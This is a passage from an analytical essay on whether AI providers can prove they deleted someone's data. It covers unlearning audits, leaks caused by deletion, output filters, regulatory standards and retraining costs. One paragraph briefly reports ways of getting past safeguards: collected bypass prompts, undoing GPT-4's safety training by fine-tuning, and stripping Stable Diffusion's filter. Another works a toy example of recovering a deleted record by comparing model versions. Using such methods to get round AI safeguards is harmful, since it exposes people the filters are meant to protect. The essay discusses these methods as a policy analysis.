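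Other work supports the doubts about approximate methods. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports that existing methods are inconsistent with the original definition of unlearning. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty of erasing individual facts to the way language models connect them. But these connections make failures somewhat predictable. A simple statistical model could predict which facts would survive, using only measurements from before unlearning. In the best case, given one fact that survived and one that did not, it would pick the survivor about 83% of the time. A provider could use such predictions to decide which requests need retraining.

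The boundary problem also becomes smaller if the provider has to state how it searched. It could tell Marta that it removed every document containing her full name together with her town or employer, and every close copy of those documents. An auditor can then estimate how much the search missed. Suppose the provider lists 180 documents, and the auditor, searching in a different way, finds 50, of which 45 are on the provider's list. The provider's search has found 90% of the auditor's documents, so the total is probably about

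180 / 0.9 = 200

and about 20 are missing. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. If both rely on her name, both will miss the blog post, and the true number will be higher. The result is still more useful to Marta than a statement that the company has deleted "her data".

A deletion requirement is harder to apply to released weights, because other people can keep copies of the model that the provider cannot recall or retrain, and whose answers it cannot filter. Bogen and colleagues note that an open model has no such safeguards of its own, so each developer who uses it would have to add them. A provider can prove a deletion only for the models it still controls. To cover the other copies, a legislature would have to impose duties on everyone who runs one.

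### What a deletion can reveal

A deletion can expose the very record that somebody wanted to remove. In the one-weight model from earlier sections, training on the records 2, 3, 5 and 6 gave a weight of 2, and retraining without Marta's record gave 2.33. The weight is half the average of the records. Anyone who sees both weights and knows how many records there were can therefore work out hers:

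4 × (2 × 2) − 3 × (2 × 2.33) = 16 − 14 = 2

Recovering a record from a real model is harder, but the same principle applies. Shrishak warns that someone who can query a model before and after unlearning may be able to deduce which data the provider deleted. Hutson and colleagues add that methods without randomness, such as the original version of sharding, are more vulnerable. An auditor can confirm a deletion by comparing the model's weights from before and after unlearning, but an attacker with both versions can use the same comparison to find out whose data was deleted.

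Handling deletion requests together reduces the risk. If the company removes the records with values 2 and 3 at the same time, the new weight is 2.75, and an observer learns only that the two deleted values add up to 5. Adding random noise also helps, as does letting only the auditor use the old version. Most of the risk comes from the deletion itself, because anyone who saved a service's old answers can compare them with the new ones, whether or not the provider has to prove anything.

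### Who loses accuracy

Deletion can also reduce a model's accuracy more for some groups than for others. Suppose a training set of one million photographs includes 1,000 from a small ethnic minority, and people in that group withdraw 100 of them. This removes only 0.01% of the dataset but a tenth of the group's examples. Overall accuracy would barely change, so the company might not notice that its system now confuses members of this group more often. Shrishak considers minority classes more exposed to this problem because real datasets are unbalanced.

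This is a serious objection to deletion but a weaker one to requiring proof, because a proof requirement adds to the harm only by making sure that providers actually delete the data. It could also help reveal the harm, since an auditor who already has access to the new model can measure its accuracy for each group. The provider could then look for replacement pictures from people who agree to their use.

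### Trade secrets and other people's data

A training log shows where a provider got its data, how it mixed it and which settings it used. Competitors would like to know this, and anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without paying for it. So a provider has good reason to refuse to let Marta inspect the log herself.

The objection is weaker when the auditor is a regulator. Staff at European data protection authorities are legally bound to professional secrecy and can examine records on the provider's premises without taking copies. Marta would then have to trust the regulator instead of the company. For small models, a zero-knowledge proof avoids the choice because it reveals neither the data nor the weights.

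Other people's privacy is harder to protect. To find out whether near-copies of Marta's pictures remain in the training set, an auditor may have to look at pictures of strangers. The provider must also keep the training data, because it cannot retrain without them. Yet data protection law bars organisations from storing personal data for longer than they need. A provider that deleted its training files promptly would find it harder to prove a later deletion than one that kept everything. Keeping the files under seal would reduce the risk, but someone could still steal them. No method of proof for trained models removes these privacy risks completely.

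### How filters and suppression lists work

A provider can control what reaches the user instead of changing the model. A typical output filter is a second, smaller model that estimates the probability that the main model's draft answer contains something forbidden, such as a home address. If the probability is above a threshold, the system blocks or edits the answer. An input filter does the same with questions. A suppression list names people or facts that the system must not return. The provider can also instruct the model in every conversation not to reveal personal information.

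Instructions and filters cost very little compared with retraining. Hutson and colleagues note that a provider can send a new instruction or an updated filter to every copy of its system within minutes. Filters also cover cases that deletion misses. If a model infers Marta's illness from other people's records, a filter may still block the answer.

But filters miss some disclosures and block some harmless answers. Suppose a service gives a million answers a day and 100 of them contain Marta's address. A filter that catches 99% of these and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest would stop 99 disclosures and about 1,000 harmless answers. Only 9% of the blocked answers would contain the address, and one disclosure a day would still get through. The provider can block fewer harmless answers by raising the filter's threshold, but then more disclosures get through.

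Determined users can get past safeguards. Hutson and colleagues describe research that collected prompts for bypassing the safeguards of several commercial systems, and other work in which researchers reversed the safety training of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with a few hundred examples. Shrishak links to an online tutorial on removing the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Anyone can remove it because the developers published the code and weights.

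A suppression list also needs information about the people it protects. Bogen and colleagues mention that Facebook once asked people to upload their intimate pictures so that it could recognise copies on its network and remove them.

A working filter protects Marta from ordinary users of the company's own service, but not from employees who can use the model directly or from later models the company builds from the same unchanged weights. If she objects to the use of her pictures for training, rather than to a particular disclosure, a filter does not address her complaint.

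### Why a regulator might accept less than deletion

Some regulators may still consider a filter enough. The French authority accepts robust filters when retraining would be disproportionate, and European courts have accepted imperfect remedies before. In a 2019 case about how widely Google had to remove search results, the Court of Justice required measures that would "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people in the EU from finding the links by searching for the name of the person who wanted them removed. It did not require Google to remove the links from every version of its search engine worldwide. Bogen and colleagues see this as the closest legal model for suppressing a system's outputs.

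Bogen and colleagues propose that judges and regulators ask for reasonable best efforts rather than a perfect result. A company might have to remove specific records from a model and suppress related information in the model's answers. If it did both properly, a regulator would not seek a huge fine just because the model could still produce something similar.

That standard would relax the duty to delete but would still require evidence. To judge a company's efforts, a regulator needs to know which records the company searched for, what it changed and how it tested the result. A company that relies on a filter also needs to show how often the filter fails. Using a substitute changes what the provider has to prove and usually makes the proof much cheaper.

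*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* goes further and argues that the law does not require providers to remove the influence of someone's data, because they can anonymise the data instead, and anonymous information is no longer personal. If so, providers could use much cheaper methods than exact or certified unlearning. But they would have to show that their models meet the EDPB's test for anonymity. For a large language model, this may be harder than showing that a list of records was deleted.

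Hutson and colleagues would match the remedy to the seriousness of the harm or the unlawful use, from targeted unlearning up to destruction of the whole model. They also expect cheaper methods to change what regulators consider proportionate. A company that could fairly refuse to retrain in 2026 might have no excuse a few years later, so it would be a mistake to exempt large models permanently because of today's costs.

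The same reasoning could apply to evidence. If a chatbot repeats a business address that Marta once published herself, a record of the filter's tests should be enough. If a company trained a face recognition model on her photographs without a legal basis, a regulator could reasonably ask for a training log or a supervised retraining. This would spare providers the most expensive proofs in minor cases. It would also give them a reason to describe cases as minor, so the regulator would have to decide which cases qualify.

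### What companies promise musicians

When negotiating with hesitant musicians, AI developers reassure them that they can always take a song out of a model later, according to *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026). Chris Castle, who runs the website MusicTechPolicy, considers this promise close to fiction. He warns that a contract to leave works out of future training does not prove that they have been removed from an existing model.

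In August 2026 Houghton reported that Castle had launched the Machine Unlearning Research Hub, which collects computer science, audio research and policy analysis so that musicians can check such promises. The hub is an advocate's project and does not test products. Houghton names no company whose product failed a test, so the article is evidence that companies use the promise in negotiations, but not that any particular product doesn't work.

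Researchers have published independent checks of unlearning methods, but not of commercial products. Gupta et al. and Sarmasarkar et al. found that methods that looked good on ordinary tests failed closer checks, so buyers should be cautious. A company that sells one of these methods, or a secret one, should have to explain why its version does better.

Houghton advises musicians never to give up permission or payment in exchange for a promise of later deletion. The advice is sensible, but the article goes too far in treating removal as infeasible, since a developer can remove a song by retraining without it if it is willing to pay for that. A musician could ask for a contract that specifies whether "removal" means leaving the song out of the next model, filtering the current model's output or retraining the current model, and that gives an independent expert access to the training records.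 If the developer refuses both terms, the musician would have to rely on trust and could factor that into the price.

### Where a proof requirement is affordable

Whether a provider can afford to prove a deletion depends mainly on the cost of retraining and on what it prepared in advance. Marta's company is in a better position than the developer of a large language model, because its model has millions of weights instead of hundreds of billions and it can search its training pictures with its own software. Its model probably belongs with the image classifiers in the table, although face recognition may lose more accuracy from sharding than simpler tasks do.

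| System | Is a proof requirement affordable now? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data in a database outside the weights | Yes | Inspectors know how to check databases, and California will require independent audits of data brokers from 2028 |
| Linear models and very small networks | Yes, even with a cryptographic proof | Eisenhofer and colleagues proved training and deletion within minutes on small datasets |
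| Image classifiers of moderate size | Usually, through supervised retraining or sharding | With shards, Bourtoule and colleagues lost less than two points of accuracy on two simpler tasks, but more than 19 on ImageNet |
| Data used only to fine-tune a language model | Often, if the provider prepared for deletion | Researchers have repeated such training exactly on a model with 2.8 billion weights and switched off add-ons in models with up to 13 billion |
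| A language model with 7 billion weights, including its original training | For some providers, a few times a year | Retraining costs roughly $370,000 |
| A model that costs about $18 million to train | Mostly when the provider is training a new version anyway | Quarterly retraining would cost $72 million a year, about half of what MiniMax spent on computing for research and development |
| The largest language models | Not for every batch of requests, but providers can afford to keep records, commit to datasets and leave data out of the next model | Quarterly retraining would cost about $2 billion a year, and even recomputing 1% of one run would cost about $5 million |
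| Copies of published weights | No | The provider cannot recall, retrain or filter copies that other people hold |
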